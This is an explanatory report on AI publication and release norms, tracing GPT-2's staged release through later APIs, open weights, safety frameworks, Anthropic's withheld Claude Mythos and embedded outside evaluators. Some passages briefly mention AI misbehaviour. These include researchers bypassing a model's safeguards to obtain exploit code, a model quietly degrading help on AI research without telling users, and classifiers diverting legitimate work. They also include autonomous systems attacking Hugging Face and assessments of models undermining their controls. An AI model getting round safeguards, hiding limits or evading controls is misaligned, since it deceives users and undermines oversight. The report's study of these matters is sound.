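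OpenAI also influenced some of the people who rejected its approach, who still published their models but now felt they had to explain why this was safe. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, had criticised the delay, but when his company published CTRL in full, it defended the decision at length on security grounds. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that teams publishing language models after GPT-2 relied heavily on arguments from computer security about when to disclose a flaw.

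### The Partnership on AI

OpenAI had hoped that AI researchers would agree on publication norms. The Partnership on AI, whose members include the largest AI companies, made the most sustained attempt to write some. In early March 2019, about three weeks after the announcement, it hosted a dinner with OpenAI. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, says that GPT-2 directly inspired the dinner.

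The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a program that finds software flaws automatically, along with its code, training data and finished model. Many thought the best time to prevent misuse was when a project was being designed, before anyone had spent money on it. They also recognised that if one laboratory withheld its work, this might delay similar work by only a few months or years, which would be useful only if someone could build defences in that time.

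Twenty researchers surveyed afterwards disagreed on whether to review research before publishing it. Some thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured review, and others wanted to share risky work only within trusted groups. They did agree that if the field restricted publication, all laboratories should follow the same rules. OpenAI had instead made its own rule and hoped that others would join in.

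The dinner had a few traceable effects. One guest, a leader at a major industrial laboratory, had recently designed its review process and left keen to explore adding a check for malicious uses, though Shevlane does not say whether the laboratory added one. By November several of the Partnership's members were trying out its ideas. Salesforce had used them in deciding how to publish CTRL. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon took advice from a Partnership committee on a competition to detect deepfake videos. These trials led companies to consult outsiders, but they did not lead to another staged release.

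Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* lists ways to publish risky work gradually. A laboratory could release it in stages, wait until defences are ready, wait until a rival is about to publish, or announce a release date in advance. Hugh Zhang had asked OpenAI for the last of these in 2019. The paper also warns that a company might use "responsible publication" as an excuse to protect its intellectual property, as some critics suspected OpenAI of doing.

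Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the white paper that came out of this work, cites GPT-2's staged release as an early trial of responsible publication. Its six recommendations are:

- Researchers should report more about their work, including its purpose, its possible consequences and the computing it used.
- They should make discussing those consequences a normal part of research.
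- Research managers should review possible consequences earlier.
- Managers should commend researchers who identify harms.
- Conferences and journals should consider in peer review how well authors have dealt with consequences.
- They should set up a separate review for risky papers.

The connection between GPT-2 and the published guidance is documented, but the guidance was voluntary and dealt mainly with papers when the most capable models were already becoming products. In 2023, the Partnership on AI issued guidance on deploying models, which advised developers of the most powerful ones to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access. This advice was also voluntary, and it was close to what OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

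Researchers were less hostile to reviewing research for potential harm before publication than the reaction on Twitter suggested. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) described a field divided over GPT-2, with some prominent critics and others who welcomed the debate. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, used GPT-2 as its main example of a dispute over publication norms. Most respondents supported such review, but fewer supported requiring researchers to share code, training data or trained models. Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review.

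This sympathy did not produce a rule. Looking back on 2019, CSET called the discussion a step in the right direction but said researchers had not agreed on firm norms. Four years after GPT-2, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found that the field still had no standards body for responsible release, or even a default organiser for discussions about it.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

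In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, told authors to include a section on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. The Partnership's white paper mentions this requirement alongside GPT-2, but one of the 2020 organisers did not trace it to OpenAI when explaining its origin to Shevlane. The organiser said that the 2019 conference had accepted a few papers that people then condemned on Twitter, including one on generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice, and that year's organisers told their successors to deal with the problem. The idea of impact statements came from a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who complained that computing papers discussed benefits and ignored risks. GPT-2 may have made the idea more acceptable.

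Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Reviewers could not reject a paper just because its statement was poor, but they could flag ethical concerns. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, the organisers sent it to ethics advisers. Of the thirteen papers that reached this stage, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data.

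In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. The shortest statements said only "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

The process had an obvious weakness as a way of controlling dangerous research, because authors submit a paper after finishing the research and often after putting it online. Prunkl and colleagues contrast this with the ethics boards that review experiments on people before they begin. Authors could also satisfy the reviewers by changing the text but not the research. In 2021 NeurIPS conditionally accepted a paper on identifying chess players from their moves, a method that might also identify people from their writing. The authors added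 a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings first, and the conference published the paper.

The separate statement lasted one year. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed potential harm. It also recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who recommended changes far more often than rejection. Other large conferences adopted versions of the process. By 2024 the NeurIPS checklist also asked about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, though authors can answer that they have none. OpenAI had raised the same question in 2019.

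### GPT-3 as a service

In June 2020 OpenAI launched an API for GPT-3, an online service that takes text from a customer's program and returns a continuation. The customer never gets the model's weights. Shevlane later called this approach structured access, meaning that people can use a model through a service its developer controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI was now selling the kind of technology it had once withheld.

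OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing a service over open weights: sales would pay for its research, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and it could respond to misuse more easily. It also wrote that malicious use had been one of its main concerns about GPT-2 in 2019 and was hard to prevent once a model was public, whereas a service allowed it to approve customers and uses. This statement is the clearest documented link between the GPT-2 episode and a later release decision.

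Unlike staged release, the API let OpenAI cut off a customer who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. Customers needed OpenAI's permission to launch an application, and the company asked who would use it, how it could go wrong and how freely users could generate text. OpenAI considered an application safer if a person checked the output or the program limited the output's length.

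The API also partly addressed the complaints of researchers, who had been OpenAI's angriest critics in 2019, by letting them experiment with GPT-3 while OpenAI kept the weights. Early academic partners included Middlebury, as well as the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers had built Grover. Tens of thousands of people applied to the academic programme, but OpenAI accepted very few at first, and those it accepted could not examine the model's internal workings.

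Shevlane's interviews suggest that OpenAI did not invent the API to prevent misuse. Around January 2020, researchers there wanted an easy way for colleagues to try GPT-3, because they learned more about a model when more people used it. Staff soon realised that the tool might be good enough to sell. Microsoft was by then an investor, and the senior employee said that showing OpenAI could make money was good for the relationship. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

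Training cost mattered just as much, because a paid service protects nobody if an equivalent model is free to download. Shevlane calls the cost barrier to copying a model a "compute moat". A single graphics chip could generally hold GPT-2, but engineers had to split GPT-3 across many machines. EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to copy GPT-3, found that even Google's free computing programme could not supply enough chips. The cloud company CoreWeave then offered to buy hardware that EleutherAI could test and use, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the deliveries. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

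Models of GPT-3's full size became available outside OpenAI in mid-2022, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers and the BigScience project published BLOOM for anyone to download. That was about two years after GPT-3, whereas the first working copy of GPT-2 had taken six months. The senior employee had called the moat "tiny" and expected it to last a year at best.

OpenAI would probably have sold access to GPT-3 even if it had published GPT-2 in full on the first day. It needed revenue, it could not charge much for a model that anyone could download, and the size of GPT-3 made the business possible. AI21, which had followed OpenAI's schedule in 2019 despite doubting that GPT-2 was dangerous, opened a similar paid service in 2021. Experience with GPT-2 influenced how OpenAI ran its service, especially the review of applications and the list of banned uses, more than it influenced the decision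 to sell access.

OpenAI also announced GPT-3 more quietly than it had announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The senior employee said that the company had delayed the paper for some months, mainly because of concerns about AGI, and had then made it deliberately dull by filling it with charts and analysis. OpenAI published no accompanying blog post. Most of the attention came in July, nearly two months after the paper, when early customers posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software.

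Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for its current approach, works best when a developer releases systems often and changes little each time. GPT-2's four versions fit this pattern fairly well because they differed mainly in size. A new flagship model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so watching how people used the old one may not show how they could misuse the new one.

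### A scale of release options

Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face, where she arranged ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale from closed to open. Staged release is one of the levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time between them to study risks | GPT-2 |
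| Hosted | A website or chat window | ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Cloud or API | A service that their own programs can use | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BLOOM |

The scale shows how much the options had widened since February 2019, when most of the argument was about whether to publish GPT-2 or withhold it. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes how a model moves along it over time. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 could now count as downloadable.

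Solaiman also plotted models by release date and openness. Openness was the trend until GPT-2, after which closed and restricted language models became more common. This timing alone is weak evidence that GPT-2 caused the change. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were usually fairly open, while larger ones were usually closed, especially at big companies. Larger models might be more dangerous, but they also cost more to train and are more valuable to keep from competitors. Google and DeepMind closed many of their models completely and did not sell access, so revenue does not explain every case.

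### Open weights return

Meta did more than any other company to end whatever norm of withholding powerful language models GPT-2 had established. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models whose second-smallest member beat GPT-3 on most standard tests. Meta cited the risk of misuse and initially gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, but someone leaked them within about a week. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

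Stability AI had run into the same problem in 2022. It planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Both companies tried a version of gradual release and lost control of the timing. OpenAI had avoided this in 2019 by sharing GPT-2 with very few partners.

Chinese developers then used open weights to compete. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning systems on many tests. Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and said that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models, according to Fortune (2025). Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, told the magazine that the value in AI was shifting from the models to the systems that businesses build around them. An open-weight model would let OpenAI reach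 customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, though it had published weights for other kinds of systems in between, including the speech transcription model Whisper. Altman had postponed gpt-oss in July for further safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 for the same reason, but this time the extra testing took less than four weeks.

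A year earlier, OpenAI had written in a comment to the NTIA that the developer of such a model should test what a malicious user could make it do by modifying it, including through fine-tuning. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version to do as well as possible on tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. Neither reached the level that OpenAI classed as high risk, and both did worse than o3, an OpenAI model already available as a service. In biology, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do beyond what other open-weight models already allowed.

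The Middlebury researchers ran a simple version of this test in 2019 by fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing. The resemblance does not prove a connection, because OpenAI's comment cites its own later work on biological risk as the model for its approach. OpenAI also weighed the results in a similar way. In November 2019 it asked how much the full GPT-2 would add to what people could already download, and Wallace and colleagues asked the same about gpt-oss. They had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, and they had it before anyone outside OpenAI could download the model.

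OpenAI's return to open weights partly reflects what it learned from GPT-2, since it tested for misuse first. But it seems to have returned when it did mainly because of competition from rivals that had not followed its earlier call for the field to be slower to publish.

### Release rules in 2026

The most formal release rules today are safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer names dangerous abilities, explains how it will test for them, and says what safeguards a model needs before release. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Under its original framework, OpenAI would not deploy a model with a "high" risk in areas such as biological weapons unless safeguards reduced that risk to "medium".

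In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI presents GPT-2's staged release, the GPT-3 API and this framework as steps in one history. That documents a connection, but the account is the company's own, written five years later, and the methods differ. In 2019 OpenAI released a version, watched what people did with it and then decided about the next, without fixing in advance what would make it stop. A safety framework is supposed to set the limits first and test the model before release. Anthropic is linked to GPT-2 mainly through Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both worked on the release. Anthropic said it had based its risk levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. The Partnership on AI had suggested borrowing from biology in a similar way in its work on publication norms, but this looks like a resemblance rather than influence.

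The first version of OpenAI's later framework covered models that could persuade people of falsehoods, a risk close to the one that led the company to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing for this risk before release and said it would handle the problem through its terms of use and by watching for misuse. Under the framework, this risk could therefore no longer stop a release.

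The same revision said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics objected to this clause, but OpenAI had reasoned similarly about GPT-2. The senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish the full version. Withholding a model achieves less once a rival has published an equivalent one, but a developer that follows this rule lets its least careful competitor determine its own standards.

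Some American states now require large developers to publish such frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens that limit to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes an Illinois law that will require annual independent audits from 2028.

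These laws are connected to GPT-2 only indirectly, through the frameworks that companies had already written. None requires developers to release models in stages. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimates, that is tens of thousands of times as many as GPT-2 needed, so the law would not cover GPT-2 today.

Limited early access is closer to what OpenAI tried in 2019. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI suggested that if a model poses severe risks, the developer could warn the operators of essential services or restrict access while they strengthen their defences. It compared this to "responsible disclosure" in computer security, the term it had used for GPT-2. This is good evidence that the GPT-2 release influenced OpenAI's later thinking. Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release in 2026, but the only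 evidence of a link to GPT-2 is that the approach was similar and some of the same people were involved. The comparison with computer security also fits better now than in 2019, because if a model can find flaws in software, programmers with early access can repair them.

Some developers of open-weight models try to remove dangerous knowledge from them before release. OpenAI filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear threats out of gpt-oss's training data. The only similarity to the 2019 delay is that OpenAI took the precaution before making the weights public. Filtering would have done little for GPT-2, because OpenAI was worried about the model's ability to write convincing prose, which it had learned from all of its training text.

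## When can a developer's warning about its own model be believed?

A developer that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, so a laboratory that wants attention may publish almost the same announcement as one that fears misuse. Readers can't tell the two apart by the wording. They can learn more from what the developer gave up by issuing the warning, whether outsiders can check it, and what the developer has committed to do next. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in February 2019 was weak on all three points. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it could find security flaws in software. Anthropic supported its warning much better, although some of its claims still rest on the company's word.

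### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and listeners can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a passenger who shouts that a lorry is coming has no reason to mislead the driver. Cheap talk is much less informative when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true, as a developer looking for customers, investors or recruits does.

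A costly signal is an act that makes a claim believable because it would be too expensive for someone without the claimed knowledge or motive. For example, a ten-year guarantee on a washing machine is more convincing than the word "reliable" printed on it, because a manufacturer that didn't trust its machines couldn't afford to offer the guarantee.

Withholding a model can work in the same way, but only within certain limits. Let c be what the developer loses by withholding the model, g the value of the publicity it gains, and h the value it puts on the harm it expects to prevent. A promoter who doesn't believe in the danger has an h of zero and withholds the model only if g is greater than c. A worried developer withholds it if g + h is greater than c. The act therefore distinguishes the two only when:

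g < c < g + h

If the loss from withholding is smaller than the value of the publicity, both developers withhold and outsiders learn nothing. If the loss is greater than g + h, neither withholds, so a developer may release a model that it privately considers risky.

Outsiders can rarely put numbers on any of these quantities. Even a perfect signal would show only that the developer believes its own warning, and people sometimes sacrifice a great deal for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. A warning therefore deserves belief only when there is evidence about the model as well as evidence that the developer is sincere.

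### What the delay cost OpenAI

OpenAI had no language-model product in February 2019, so it turned away no customers by withholding GPT-2. It also would not have earned anything directly by publishing the weights.

The delay hurt OpenAI in other ways. Its staff spent time negotiating with research partners and watching forums for misuse. The company also missed out on some of the outside research that a published model attracts, as Google's BERT had. The greatest harm was probably to its standing among AI researchers, and at least one senior employee had expected a bad reaction.

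Delaying GPT-2's full release made OpenAI well known outside its field. Nobody has measured what the company gained from the publicity or lost from the delay, but the gain could easily have been larger. A company that cared nothing about misuse might therefore have made the same choice, so outsiders could learn little about OpenAI's motives from the decision.

The private proposal to hold the model back until after the 2018 midterm elections is more informative, because a private proposal brings no publicity, so even a small sacrifice suggests real concern. But nobody outside OpenAI knew about the proposal in 2019, so critics who suspected a publicity stunt had little reason to rule one out.

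### Four tests of a danger claim

A reader who cannot see into a company can still put four tests to its warning.

The warning should name a specific harm, including who could cause it and what the model would let them do that they could not do already. A developer risks nothing by warning that AI "could be misused," because that warning can never turn out to be false.

Outsiders should be able to check the evidence, but the best proof of a dangerous ability may also help people use it. A developer can partly solve this problem by publishing details after the danger has passed, or by letting a trusted outsider examine the model.

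The warning should also have a real cost for the developer, ideally one greater than the publicity is worth.

Finally, the developer should state in advance what would lead it to release the model. This limits its freedom and lets readers check later whether it kept its word. A promise to release the model "when it is safe" hardly counts, because the developer alone decides when that is.

A sincere warning can fail some of these tests, especially if the developer is small or the danger is new. OpenAI's February announcement did poorly on all four. OpenAI listed misuses without saying how much the full model would add to what people could already do. Outsiders could judge from the samples and the small model how well GPT-2 wrote, but not whether anyone would use it for propaganda. The company risked no revenue and stated no condition for releasing the larger models.

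The warning was easier to assess by August 2019. Outside researchers had tested GPT-2's news stories on readers, and OpenAI had stated a condition for publishing the full model and later kept to it. But by then most people had already made up their minds about the warning, and a working copy of the full model was about to appear.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a system. Anthropic said that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws the software's developers did not know about, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web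 browser.

Anthropic gave three examples:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times
- several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine

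The maintainers of these programs had patched all these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many other flaws that still had no patch, the company published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the string, but if Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the strings match. A match would prove that the company had written the description by April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the model had found it without help.

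OpenAI could not have done anything similar in 2019. Maintainers can check whether their software has a reported flaw, but nobody could check in the same way whether GPT-2 would make propaganda cheaper.

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead of the public. Eleven partners joined it at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source security. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose.

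The company hoped to eventually let customers use models of this class. It said that before doing so it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them first on a less risky model.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary. He published *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) on the day of the announcement, so his judgement rests on Anthropic's evidence, not on an independent trial of the model.

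### Release, suspension and return

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to selected organisations |
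| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of special access for security professionals |

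When someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, smaller AI systems called classifiers redirect the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Some legitimate scientific and security work would therefore also go to the weaker model.

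One restriction made Fable 5 give worse help with research on AI without telling users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an angry reaction, including from the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the model so that it notifies users. Hidden limits also make outside testing harder, because a tester who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model was incapable or restricted.

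The suspension began with a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

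Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose in the dispute, argued that the report had revealed nothing special. The company said its tests showed that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, testers at the US Department of Commerce agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

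In April, Anthropic stood to gain if people believed that its model could do what others could not, but by June it stood to gain if they believed that the model's disputed behaviour was ordinary. The two claims are compatible, because the first was about the model's full abilities and the second was about what had got past the safeguards. But a reader who distrusted the warning because it suited Anthropic should have been just as careful with the reassurance.

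### The test with small models

The best-known challenge to the April claims came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports that AISLE gave small, cheap open-weight models the relevant code for the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, and that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". Fort concluded that ability in this area does not rise smoothly with a model's size, and that the advantage lies in the whole system that security experts build around a model.

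Fort's conclusion suited AISLE, which builds such a system, but it was more moderate than some of the claims people used it to support. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the security expert Bruce Schneier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Cal Newport among the commentators who quoted the test. It says that sceptics widely cited the test as showing that Anthropic had greatly overstated what Mythos could do. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second test with similar results and says that critics accused Anthropic of fearmongering.

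If small models could find the same flaws, Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic had implied, and withholding it would protect people less. Researchers made a similar argument about GPT-2 in 2019.

The essay's main reply is that the small models had a far easier task. AISLE told them which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, and gave them hints. By Anthropic's account, Mythos had searched whole programs almost without guidance. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, one commenter compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack and the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw.

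The same commenter pointed to false positives. The small models flagged a flaw in all 18 trials that had one, but also in 12 of the 18 trials that had none. Such a tool would be close to useless on its own for searching a large program. If one function (a small unit of a program) in a thousand has a flaw, and the tool flags every flawed function and two thirds of the others, somebody has to read about 667 reports for each real flaw.

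In an exchange with the essay's author, Fort answered that critics were confusing these "toy experiments" with what AISLE's full system could do. That system chooses which code to examine, analyses it in steps and filters out false reports, rather than relying on a small model's first guess. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* had already compared AISLE with Anthropic using only publicly recorded flaws. In one release cycle of FreeBSD, an operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, each company had three entries in the public catalogue. An academic project at Berkeley that tracks AI-discovered flaws ranked AISLE first in three of its eight categories.

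This is much better evidence than the test with isolated code, because the flaws were new and the software's maintainers had accepted them. It shows that at least one other company besides Anthropic had an AI system that could find serious flaws. The numbers for FreeBSD are tiny, though, and Fort acknowledged that both companies might have findings they could not yet reveal. The comparison also doesn't show how well Mythos turns a flaw into a working attack, an ability Anthropic had stressed as much as finding flaws. The Decoder notes that neither small-model test ruled out an advantage for Mythos there.

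To resolve the dispute, someone would have to test both systems on the same complete programs, with the same budget and no hints, and then count confirmed flaws and false reports. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could do that in April.

Even if AISLE is entirely right, its results weaken only the claim that Mythos was unique. AI systems that can find thousands of flaws could still be dangerous, and if cheap models inside a good system can match Mythos, more people can find such flaws than Anthropic suggested. The results therefore make withholding one model look less useful and preparing defences look more urgent.

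### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software patches are a useful check on a developer's claim that its model is dangerous, because maintainers generally change their code only when they agree that something is wrong. Most maintainers also have no interest in promoting an AI company.

By this measure, Anthropic could confirm only part of its claim in April. It published technical details of some flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others, it published only hashes and promised to reveal the details once the flaws were fixed.

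The unpatched flaws are hard to interpret because many may be real and waiting for overworked volunteers to fix them, while some may be minor or mistaken. The patched examples support Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find serious flaws that people had missed for years, but they do not establish that it had found thousands. The unpatched flaws also point to a weakness in the plan to give defenders a head start, because finding flaws faster helps defenders only if someone fixes those flaws before attackers find them.

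### Mythos on the four tests

| Test | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | Four misuses that OpenAI could imagine | Attackers finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software |
| Evidence outsiders can check | Samples, a paper and the smallest model, but no measurements of misuse | Patched flaws and hashes of others, but no public access to the model |
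| Cost to the developer | No revenue, some standing among researchers | Delayed sales, up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations |
| Condition for release | None, only a promised discussion | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, with no measurable threshold |

Anthropic's warning about Mythos is strongest in naming a specific harm and giving evidence that others can check. Outsiders could have publicly refuted the claim, for example if the maintainers of OpenBSD had denied that the flaw existed.

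The cost to Anthropic is hard to judge from the sums alone. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic sells access to language models, and for nine weeks it kept one of its best from most of its customers. But it counts the credits at its own prices, and running the model probably costs it less than it charges. Giving a valuable customer a free trial is also a normal way to sell software. The partners include some of the richest companies in the world, and Anthropic told them they would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. Anthropic almost certainly gave up more than OpenAI had, but outsiders can't tell whether it gave up more than the publicity was worth. The government imposed the three-week suspension in June, so it isn't evidence about Anthropic's sincerity either way.

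Anthropic's condition for release was clearer than anything OpenAI had stated in February 2019, and its June release was broadly consistent with that condition. The public got the model behind classifiers, and selected partners got the version with fewer safeguards. But the company had not said how many dangerous requests the classifiers had to stop, and it judged for itself whether they were good enough. Nine weeks was also a short time for defenders to repair thousands of flaws, if Anthropic's count was right.

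### Assessors inside the companies

A developer that withholds a model can't let everyone examine it, and it may have good reasons not to publish its best evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting outside assessors work inside the company, and in November OpenAI announced a similar arrangement. The assessors can review confidential evidence and tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusions.

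Testing a finished model from outside has limits. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR concluded that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress, relying partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some risks arise long before release. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo argues that nobody could have caught this by testing the final version of a model.

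Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to remove certain confidential details. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed, though it removed nothing from that review.

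On 5 November, METR published its first results from a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

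METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

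Readers of such a report still can't check the reasoning. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a flattering conclusion. METR has also been willing to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

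OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists four organisations with separate tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
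| METR | Misbehaviour during training, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | First phase covers one large training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get a version from which OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information.

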